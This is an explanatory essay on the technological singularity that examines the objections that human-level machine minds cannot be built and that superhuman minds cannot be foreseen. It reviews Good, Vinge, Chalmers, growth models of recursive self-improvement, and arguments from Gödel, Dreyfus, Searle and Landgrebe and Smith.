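# Two objections to the technological singularity: that human-level machine minds cannot be built, and that superhuman minds cannot be foreseen

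## The singularity claim and the two objections to it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which machines become more intelligent than people and take over technical progress. After that, change would be too fast or too strange for people to follow. Most people who expect it rely on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a better one in less time than the previous generation took.

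Critics have raised many objections to the idea of a singularity, including one about whether it can begin and one about whether its outcome can be foreseen. The feasibility objection is that people cannot build machines equal to humans in general ability, or cannot build them within any period that matters. If this is correct, the process never starts. The unknowability objection is that humans cannot predict or understand what minds far above their own would do. In that case the process may still start, but every forecast of where it leads is a guess, including forecasts by people who look forward to it.

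### From von Neumann to Vinge

The term "singularity" goes back to a conversation between the mathematician John von Neumann and his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, Ulam recalled discussing how technology and human ways of life were changing ever faster, so that history seemed to approach "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and reads von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress rather than superhuman intellect.

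The statistician I. J. Good introduced the superhuman intellect in 1965, when he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

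Good moves quickly from "better machines than people can design" to an explosion, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills in the step between in *The Singularity*. Suppose humans design a machine more intelligent than themselves. Since it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Chalmers adds that the series follows only if every machine does what it is capable of doing. The reasoning also does not establish how large the steps are. Intelligence could rise with every generation and still only approach a limit, for instance if each gain were half the one before, so Good's argument needs a further premise about how fast the gains come. Growth models, sets of equations that relate the rate of technical progress to the people, machines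 and resources producing it, are attempts to supply that premise.

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected the word to the mechanism and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could arrive in several ways: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely linked to computers that each pair counted as one superhuman mind, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He expected rapid change because of a comparison with the past. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such trials faster still would open a gap as wide as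 the one between humans and animals.

He also claimed, as Good had not, that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate seriously had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and that their best efforts now ended in the unknowable.

### The 1998 exchange

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson tried to get this idea examined properly. He complained that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) describes how he invited 34 people to write comments on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

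Vinge began his replies by reducing his position to two claims. The first is that the creation of superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years. The second is that superhuman intelligence, once it exists, would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second claim is much weaker than the claim of an opaque wall, because "less understandable" is a matter of degree. Vinge called it the mild form of what he believed, and said that his intuition still favoured the strong form.

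One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) set out a case for expecting superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. In the exchange he pointed out that people were using "the singularity" for at least three separate claims. Verticality is the claim that technical progress will become so fast that its curve looks almost vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that minds far beyond the human level will come into existence. Unpredictability is the claim that people cannot know what the world will be like afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it is possible to accept some and reject others, and Bostrom himself doubted Unpredictability even assuming the other two were true. Vinge answered that he saw Verticality as just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence.

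Writers continued to use the term in different senses after that. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg counts nine meanings in the literature. Some have little to do with intelligence, such as the point at which growth along an S-shaped curve starts to slow, or a crisis caused by a society's own growing complexity. He finds three main groupings, which he traces to Bostrom: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, and a prediction horizon, beyond which forecasts are no better than guesses. Another meaning on his list, progress that becomes infinite at a definite date, has few if any believers. Sandberg regrets that the name has nevertheless led people to assume that every version involves an infinity, and to ignore the whole subject as unphysical. Vinge also rejected the infinity. He explained that he had borrowed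 the term from general relativity to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it.

Hanson was disappointed with the result of his experiment. In the posts selected from Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he concludes that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast. This is a little unfair to Vinge, whose 1993 essay does argue that the change will be fast, though only by analogy. But Hanson had found a real difficulty, because a critic who refutes one of Bostrom's claims usually leaves some other version of the singularity unrefuted.

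### Chalmers's premises

The most careful version of the argument is the one in Chalmers's paper, which sets it out in numbered steps so that opponents can see what they need to deny. He distinguishes grades of machine. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and this is what he means by superintelligence. The argument then goes:

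1. There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. Therefore there will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters).

Chalmers names the premises equivalence, extension and amplification. Good's reasoning supports the later steps, and the first needs support of its own.

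In the bracketed phrases, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these periods to be cautious, since most advocates of the singularity spoke of decades for every stage. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research, or lack of interest. Chalmers avoids defining a defeater as whatever prevents a singularity, because his conclusion would then be the nearly trivial claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

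He also assumes that intelligence exists, that different systems can meaningfully be compared by it, and that it is measured by outward behaviour. So a machine that produces the work of a superhuman physicist counts as superhuman whether or not it is conscious.

Other writers define these levels differently. A human-level machine, in the sense most of the debate requires, can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people do. That is a higher standard than matching an average human, and the difference matters for Good's argument because the average human does not design computers. A machine that barely met Chalmers's definition of AI could not yet take over its own improvement, so the argument needs the extension premise to get from that machine to one that can. Superintelligence usually means a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.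 This is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine and a lower standard than the comparison with the mouse.

Whole brain emulation, one proposed way to reach the human level, is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Chalmers bases one of his arguments for the equivalence premise on it. It also poses a problem for the feasibility objection, because the builders of an emulation would copy a mind without first having to work out how minds produce intelligence.

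### What each objection denies

Someone who raises the feasibility objection denies premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 may still be true, but they are conditionals whose conditions are never met, so the singularity does not follow from them.

How much an objector has to prove depends on the target. Someone who thinks human-level machines are 150 years away disagrees with Vinge, whose predicted window ends in 2030, but not with Chalmers, who allowed for centuries. To defeat premise 1, an objector must show either a very long delay or a barrier that no amount of work could overcome. Objections about resources are harder to classify. If a human-level machine would take more resources than any society could spare, people might lack the capacity to build it, or they might have the capacity but be in unfavourable circumstances. Chalmers concedes that the line is blurry and thinks it matters little for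 his purposes. It matters more to an objector, because lack of capacity makes premise 1 false, whereas unfavourable circumstances are a defeater, and the argument already allows for defeaters.

The singularity claim can also be made without premise 1. Two of Vinge's routes, biological improvement and closer links between people and computers, start from human brains and need no machine that equals a human by itself. Some versions of the claim do not include human-level intelligence as a starting condition. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who has examined the singularity hypothesis critically, describes it as beginning with the supposition that artificial agents gain the ability to improve their own intelligence. If a machine could do that while remaining worse than people at much else, a proof that machines cannot fully match humans would not rule out this version of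 the singularity.

The unknowability objection, by contrast, contradicts none of the premises. Vinge asserted unknowability as part of his own position, but it becomes an objection when someone uses it against the forecasts. If nobody can understand what superhuman minds would do, and those minds would determine what happens after they appear, then nobody can predict what follows, including the promised cures and the feared extinction. The objection doesn't affect Chalmers's conclusion, which is only that superintelligence will exist.

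Chalmers's third premise is more vulnerable to this objection because it is a forecast about minds more intelligent than any human, namely that they will build something much more intelligent still. He defends it by arguing that such machines would be able to do so, and he counts any lack of interest as a defeater. This preserves the premise, but someone who accepts strong unknowability cannot judge how likely that defeater is, since AI+ might find the project pointless. The objection can therefore leave every step of the argument intact and still remove most grounds for confidence that events will follow it.

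Defenders of the forecasts can answer that people can know roughly how large the change will be without knowing its details. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, which makes unpredictability part of its definition, argues that people can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas beyond present human conception without being able to say which ideas. Whether this answer concedes too much or too little to the objection depends on how unknowable the future is supposed to be, and Vinge made stronger and weaker versions of that claim.

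### Who holds which, and whether anyone can hold both

The objections have tended to come from different people. Vinge wrote in his replies that the most frequent criticism in his earlier conversations was doubt that people could make artificial minds equal to human ones, while Hanson's commentators most often criticized Vinge's claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Max More, another of the thirteen, similarly said that far more of the wider public doubted human-level AI than doubted the jump from there to superintelligence. More himself was sure that human-level AI would come but thought the next step much harder than its advocates supposed, which makes him a critic of premises 2 and 3 and a supporter of neither objection. These are impressions, since nobody counted the objections. People who accept an invitation to discuss the singularity are also likely to find its starting point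 more plausible than most people do.

A person can consistently hold both objections, although someone who says that superhuman minds will never exist may seem to have no business saying what they would be like. The second objection can be a conditional claim that if such minds are built after all, nobody can say what they will do.

Vinge, the leading advocate of the view that superhuman minds cannot be foreseen, came close to holding both objections himself. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the discussion list (Vinge 1998, in *Singularity*), he ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood. He put a very fast takeoff first and no singularity at all second, because programmers never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity. In the same message he admitted that he enjoyed speculating about the world after the singularity, usually after acknowledging that he had no business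 doing so.

Holding both objections creates a problem, though. A person who is 90% sure that human-level machines are impossible still has to consider the 10% chance that they are possible, and would normally ask how good or bad that outcome would be before deciding how much attention it deserves. Someone who also holds the strong form of the unknowability objection has no way to answer that question.

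## How growth models describe self-improvement

Good's argument leaves out how fast the gains come. Growth models add an equation for this rate, so anyone can work out what follows and see which assumption produces the result.

The simplest models track one quantity, the level of some technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable AI system with half the computation. On the paper's simplest measure, the computation needed to train a model that matches the 2019 language model GPT-2, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

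### The growth equation

Let X be the level of the technology and X′ the speed at which it rises. The equation is

X′ = g·X^φ

where g is a positive constant and the exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly the present level affects further progress. At φ = 0 the level has no effect, and X rises by the same amount every year. At φ = 1, doubling the level doubles the speed of progress.

Suppose X has just doubled. The next doubling has to add twice as much as the last one did, but progress is now 2^φ times as fast. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the last, and there are three cases:

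- **φ below 1.** Each doubling takes longer than the one before. With φ = 1/2, for example, it takes 1.41 times as long. Growth slows in percentage terms, but it never stops, and X eventually passes any level one cares to name.
- **φ equal to 1.** Every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth.
- **φ above 1.** Each doubling takes less time than the one before, by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. If φ = 2, g = 1 and X starts at 1, the solution is X = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and at t = 1 it is infinite. This is a finite-time singularity.

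*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012) repeats a well-known illustration of the third case by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his example, computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once machines do the research, it speeds up as their computers do. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and the whole series is over in four years. In this example, φ is 2.

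Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the three cases by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. In the equation above, φ is the elasticity of progress with respect to the level already reached. When φ exceeds 1, growth speeds up even if nobody adds researchers or computers, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that become infinite in finite time, a much narrower sense than Good's. They also dispute Good's "unquestionably", because machines that design better machines may face diminishing returns.

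The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is also ambiguous. In a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or research with no humans involved. Any φ above 0 counts as feedback, so evidence that AI helps to improve AI does not show whether progress will accelerate.

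### Returns to research

The growth equation does not explain φ. For machines that do their own research, φ follows from the returns to research, r, which economists can try to measure. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, define r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Cumulative input is all the effort spent so far, so doubling today's workforce does not immediately double it. If doubling the total effort doubles the efficiency of software, r is 1, and if it quadruples the efficiency, r is 2.

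Let S be the level of software and E the total research effort spent on it, both set to 1 at the start. The definition of r then gives

S = E^r

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the number of computers stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates twice as fast:

E′ = S

Putting the two together gives E′ = E^r, which is the growth equation again with r as the exponent. Total effort, and software with it, becomes infinite in finite time if r is above 1. (Written for S alone, the exponent is 2 − 1/r, which also exceeds 1 exactly when r does.)

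To double S, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Twice as many AI researchers do that work, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1). At r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much work as the last and takes 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much work and takes 1.35 times as long.

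The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 years | no limit |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years | no limit |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

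The equation reaches infinity in finite time only if r is above 1, but early growth is similar just above and just below that threshold. The first ten doublings take 10.3 years at r = 0.99 and 9.7 years at r = 1.01, although only the second case ends in a singularity, after 146 years.

This derivation assumes that twice as many researchers get through twice as much useful work in a year. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general rule in 1995, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to AI. With F for the research effort going on at a given moment, the rule is

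S′/S = θ·S^(−β)·F^λ

The constant θ sets the scale, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as the level rises. The parameter λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more people work at once, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The returns to research are r = λ/β. If AI systems supply all the effort on a fixed stock of computers, F is proportional to S, and the growth rate of S varies as S^(λ−β). This rate rises if λ is larger than β, which again means r above 1.

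λ therefore affects the pace of progress but not the threshold. With r = 1.2 and λ = 1/2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and all of them together take about 18 times as long as the first, instead of 9.2 times. Someone who knows only that r is 1.2 can say that progress accelerates but not how fast.

Epoch AI points out that fixing the number of computers makes the model conservative, since more computers would mean more AI researchers. But the model also assumes that research requires only thinking. If progress also depends on experiments that use a lot of computing power, the model overstates the case for a singularity.

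### Solomonoff's model

The earliest full model of machines speeding up their own development is by Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts from the moment when machines with roughly human problem-solving ability exist and begin to join the people who do computer science. He therefore takes for granted what the feasibility objection denies. The model has two equations:

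C′ = R·x

x′/x = A·C

C is the size of the computer science community, including machines, in units where the human community is 1. R is the rate of spending on AI, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. C grows at a rate equal to R times x in the first equation. In the second, x grows at a percentage rate proportional to C, with A as the constant of proportionality. Solomonoff chose A = 0.173 so that the human community on its own would double x every four years, as he thought it was doing in 1985.

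Combining the equations gives

C′ = R + A·(C² − 1)/2

When C is large, the C² term dominates, so the community eventually follows the growth equation with φ = 2. C then becomes infinite at a definite date for any spending above zero. R = 1 means spending enough in a year to buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price. Integrating the equation gives a singularity after 4.5 years for R = 1, 11.0 years for R = 0.1 and 21.4 years for R = 0.01. (Solomonoff printed 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51, which Sandberg repeats, but these are about a tenth of a year too high.) Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the singularity take less than five times as long, because computing keeps getting cheaper.

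Solomonoff's own estimate used R = 0.1. He guessed that ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million in 2025, and he assumed spending of $10 million a year from then on. He thought infinite growth was too high an estimate, but wrote that the community could probably grow at least a hundredfold over the next 11 years.

In the equation, C takes almost ten years to reach 10, about one more year to reach 100, and another six weeks to become infinite. By the time C reaches 100, a dollar has to buy about 8,700 times as much computing as at the start. That is thirteen doublings in 11 years, whereas the old rate would have given fewer than three.

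Solomonoff knew that this was the weak point. He called the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing the critical part of the equations, and said that for technologies not yet discovered people had only "a faith based on performance of the past". His second equation is also more generous than it looks, because it assumes that every doubling of x takes the same amount of research, whereas in the software model each doubling takes more work than the last. He added in an afterthought that he had perhaps been too cautious, since the parts of one large machine can share everything they know and so achieve more than the same number of separate scientists. Neither effect comes with a measurement of its size.

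### Can the exponent exceed 1?

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec derived a singularity in a similar way. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by the same factor. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as it had for decades. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, speed V follows V′ = V² and becomes infinite. When he combined human and computer contributions, knowledge grew linearly for a long time, then accelerated and also reached a singularity.

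Moravec then called his assumption "surely too optimistic". A better algorithm and a better circuit multiply each other's effects, but much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker links between knowledge and speed, but the model still produced a singularity until he made speed directly proportional to knowledge, when progress became only exponential.

Moravec later discussed the equations with Vinge and with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity. Sandberg quotes Kurzweil's objection that an exponent greater than 1 is "difficult to justify on theoretical grounds". Kurzweil thought he could defend a weaker assumption, that a network's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, n. The network's total value then grows as n·log n, which is slower than any power of n above 1. Progress at that rate gives a double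 exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but nothing becomes infinite. Kurzweil thought the data might support a double exponential, and he tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed so unlikely.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, calculated how little separates growth that reaches infinity in finite time from growth that does not. With g and the starting level both set to 1, an exponent of 1.1 puts the singularity at t = 10 and an exponent of 1.01 puts it at t = 100. The date recedes as the exponent falls towards 1, but the singularity disappears only when the exponent reaches 1. Under Kurzweil's logarithmic equation, X′ = X·(1 + log X), growth accelerates for ever but never reaches infinity. Squaring the logarithm gives X′ = X·(1 + log² X), which has a singularity at t = 1.57.

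Past observations are unlikely to settle a difference that fine. If both curves start from X = 1, the one without a singularity is higher until about t = 1.1, by which time X has grown almost eightfold. An observer comparing them before then could easily mistake the curve without a singularity for the one that has it.

Kurzweil's case against exponents above 1 is not strong. In a model he published, knowledge speeds its own growth, but the resources available for computation rise exponentially regardless of knowledge. Sandberg questions that assumption, since a more knowledgeable society would presumably be richer and build more computers. Any such feedback pushes the exponent above 1 and produces the infinity Kurzweil wanted to avoid. In the software model, the exponent also exceeds 1 whenever r does, and r has to be measured because economists can't rule out a value of 1.2 from theory alone.

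### What the infinity means

Like Kurzweil, the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen rejected equations that lead to infinity. Sandberg describes their 2007 paper, which set two conditions for a plausible account of how knowledge grows. Knowledge must not become infinite at any future date, and it must not have been zero at any past date. An exponent above 1 breaks the first condition, and an exponent below 1 breaks the second because knowledge falls to zero at a definite date when the equation is run backwards. Only exponential growth, where the exponent is exactly 1, meets both conditions.

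But Cunningham and colleagues report that the exponent is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so this test would reject the equation in the cases where the data support it best. Sandberg argues that it is a mistake to require a highly simplified model to hold for all time. Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, but astronomers still use it to calculate orbits and conclude that it fails at very short distances. Solomonoff read his own equations this way, remarking that infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid as the infinity approaches.

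The growth must eventually stop. Hutter thinks the laws of physics probably rule out a strict singularity, but notes that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that progress could transform the world before reaching them. Davidson and colleagues say that accelerating growth is always part of an S-shaped curve, because returns fall as a technology nears its limits.

Multiplying the right-hand side of the equation by (1 − X/K) adds a ceiling at K, the highest level the technology can reach. Growth then stops at K instead of going to infinity. When X is at 1% of the ceiling, this slows progress by only 1%, too little to notice in real data. An equation with a singularity can therefore describe the early part of a process very well even though the process ends at a plateau. But acceleration may end long before the plateau. With the exponent that corresponds to r = 1.2, percentage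 growth in the capped model peaks when the technology reaches a seventh of its ceiling.

Human population is the best historical test of a model in which growth reaches infinity at a finite date. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that larger populations produce more ideas and that better technology feeds more people. If living standards stay at subsistence level, population then follows the growth equation with φ = 2, and each doubling should take half as long as the last. The dates that Davidson and colleagues give roughly fit this. World population doubled from about 200 million to 400 million in the 1,100 years after the year 0, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, each on average 0.44 times as long as the one before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* whose title gave Friday 13 November 2026 as "Doomsday", the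 date when a curve of this type reaches infinity.

According to Sandberg, population has not fitted the curve since 1970. Another doubling on the old pattern would have produced 12.8 billion people before 2020, but the world has about 8 billion. One explanation he reports is that people began to have fewer children and invest more in each, which Kremer's assumption about subsistence leaves out. The curve had described many centuries of acceleration reasonably well. It failed more than fifty years before the date at which it reaches infinity, and nothing in the equation indicated when it would fail.

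The same uncertainty applies to machines that improve themselves. Cunningham and colleagues stress that elasticities need not stay constant, and that progress may come in "growth spurts" that fade. Some parts of AI software have little room left to improve. If a routine already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year. If r stays there for ten doublings, software improves a thousandfold in a little over six years. If r drops well below 1 after three doublings, software improves eightfold in under three years and then slows down. The growth equation describes both cases correctly, but it does not predict how many doublings to expect.

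## Arguments that a human-level machine mind is impossible in principle

Growth models begin with machines that can already do research. If nobody can ever build such a machine, the models don't apply, whatever the value of r. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that nobody can, for reasons that more money, time or computing power would not change. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calls such doubts well taken but controversial. He grants human-level AI for the sake of argument and attacks the growth assumptions instead.

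Chalmers's first premise is about what a machine can do, judged by its behavior, and it allows any kind of artificial system. To show that it is false in principle, an objector must find something that people can do but no artificial system ever could.

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that mathematicians can do something no machine can, and the mathematician Roger Penrose extended the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Both men rely on a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a list of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a machine could check every step.

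A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F proved G, G would be false. F would also prove the denial of G, because confirming that a particular proof exists takes only simple arithmetic, so F would be inconsistent. Since F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

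The argument against machines then takes four steps:

1. Whatever a machine can prove is the output of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something the machine cannot, and since this holds for every F, no machine equals the mathematician.

Step 3 is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and a reasonably strong F can prove that conditional too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. She may be confident of this for a simple system, but the F in this argument supposedly generates everything she can prove. She would therefore have to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction, and nobody knows that. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a system meant to provide a foundation for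 arithmetic without noticing that it contained a contradiction, which Bertrand Russell pointed out to him in 1902.

Lucas answered that human contradictions are slips, which people correct when they notice them. But a programmer can make a machine withdraw its errors too, and correcting the errors they notice does not prove, for either the person or the machine, that no unnoticed contradiction remains. Penrose was more careful and first concluded only that mathematicians do not use a procedure they could *know* to be sound. They might still use a sound procedure that nobody has identified, as one would expect if evolution had shaped it. Penrose argued that this is implausible, but Gödel's theorem does not rule it out.

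Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, classes this argument as a claim that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, can do what people do. Penrose thinks the brain works by physical processes, including quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that even if the argument works, engineers could build artificial systems that use the same processes, since the first premise does not require a digital computer.

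This reply defends the premise but weakens the conclusions drawn from it. In the software growth model, the number of artificial researchers grows because a more efficient program lets the same computers run more copies. If every artificial mind needed its own specialised quantum hardware, better software alone would not increase their number.

### Skill and written rules

In a 1972 book, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from everyday skill instead of mathematics. He said that people who drive, cook or hold a conversation rarely consult rules. They notice what matters because they have bodies, needs and years of practice in a shared way of life. Suppose a programmer tries to write this background down as rules. "Stop at a red light" has exceptions, such as when a police officer waves the traffic on, so the programmer adds a rule for police officers. That rule needs further rules for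 recognising a real officer and for telling when the officer is waving at a friend. Each rule works only for someone who already has the background to apply it. Dreyfus concluded that a computer, which has only rules and stored facts, would never acquire that background.

This was a good criticism of AI research at the time, when programmers tried to write knowledge down as facts and rules. It applies much less to systems that learn. In machine learning, programmers write a procedure that adjusts a network's numerical settings until its outputs fit a large set of examples. They don't write rules for recognising a face, and often nobody can say what rules the finished network follows. The computer still follows exact rules for adding and multiplying numbers, but Dreyfus's regress concerns rules about things such as traffic and police officers. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus accepted the brain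 might be a similar mechanical system, one that works below the level of symbols and rules.

Dreyfus later accepted that networks escape the regress, and he shifted his objection to how they generalise. Examples can be generalised in countless ways, and he thought a network would generalise as people do only if it had a body and needs like theirs. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith (2019) make a related claim about language. They argue that speakers leave much unsaid, and that nobody can fully recover it from the words alone. But language models trained mostly on text now handle a good deal of what people leave unsaid, so some of the background evidently leaves traces in writing. How much does so is a question for experiment. If intelligence does need a body, engineers can give a machine one.

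The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the worry about relevance more technical. A thinker who learns a new fact has to work out which of its other beliefs the fact affects. Computing this exactly is intractable in general, meaning that the work grows unmanageably fast with the number of beliefs. Guerzhoy observes that nobody claims people always solve this problem exactly. People presumably use rough shortcuts, and a machine that did the same could match them.

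### The Chinese Room

In 1980, John Searle granted for the sake of argument that a computer could answer questions as well as a person. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the characters by shape and pass back others. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. A computer also manipulates symbols according to their form, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

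A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, but an intelligence explosion does not depend on the outcome. Good's argument requires machines that produce better designs, and a room that passed out blueprints for a faster computer would meet that requirement whether or not anyone inside understood them.

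In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies, one for every possible exchange up to some length. It would talk sensibly without thinking. The example is a problem for anyone who, like Chalmers, defines intelligence by behaviour. Chalmers accepts that critics may want to withhold the word "intelligent", but points out that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world anyway.

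Searle rejected the idea that running a program is sufficient by itself for having a mind. He also did not think that only living things could have minds. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes him as accepting that human bodies, including their brains, are machines.

### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith describe their position as one step beyond Searle's, because they deny the performance. Their 2019 paper treats open-ended conversation as a necessary condition for general intelligence. A program can only carry out a mathematical model, they argue, and human dialogue varies so much that no type of model fits it and no amount of data would be enough to train one. Chatbots that converse on almost any subject have since made this harder to defend, but Landgrebe and Smith have also extended the argument from dialogue to the whole mind. Rapaport,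 a computer scientist at Smith's own university, reconstructs the longer version from their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Its main steps are:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human mind and brain in software.
2. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
3. The human brain is a complex system.
4. Nobody can construct an adequate predictive model of a complex system.

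A complex system, in this sense, is one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give the most weight to another property, non-ergodicity. A process is non-ergodic when the average over one long history differs from the average across many parallel histories. In an ergodic process the two averages are equal, so a long record of the past is a reliable sample of what can happen.

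They illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5% a round, but a single player's money shrinks by about 5% a round over time, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with $100, the expected amount after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the median player has about 50 cents.

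In machine learning theory, a system that does well on its training data is guaranteed to do well later only if the later data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations from a different distribution, so the guarantee never applies.

The gamble shows that non-ergodicity does not prevent modelling, since one line of arithmetic describes it completely. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple case does not generalise to real complex systems, but then some other property must prevent those systems from being modelled. The lack of a guarantee also does not prove that a machine would fail, since people too learn from a limited past and then meet new situations with no guarantee of success. Rapaport argues that if humans cope with a complex world using incomplete knowledge, anyone who claims that machines cannot do so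 needs to identify what else humans have.

Rapaport's other main criticism is that Landgrebe and Smith have not justified the word "cannot". They claim a mathematical impossibility and compare it to the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof of their own claim. Their evidence is that existing mathematics has failed with complex systems and that eminent physicists saw no prospect of a breakthrough. This supports the claim that nobody knows how to build such models, but not the stronger claim that nobody ever could.

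As I read the argument, the first step is the easiest to reject, because an engineer can build something without being able to model it.

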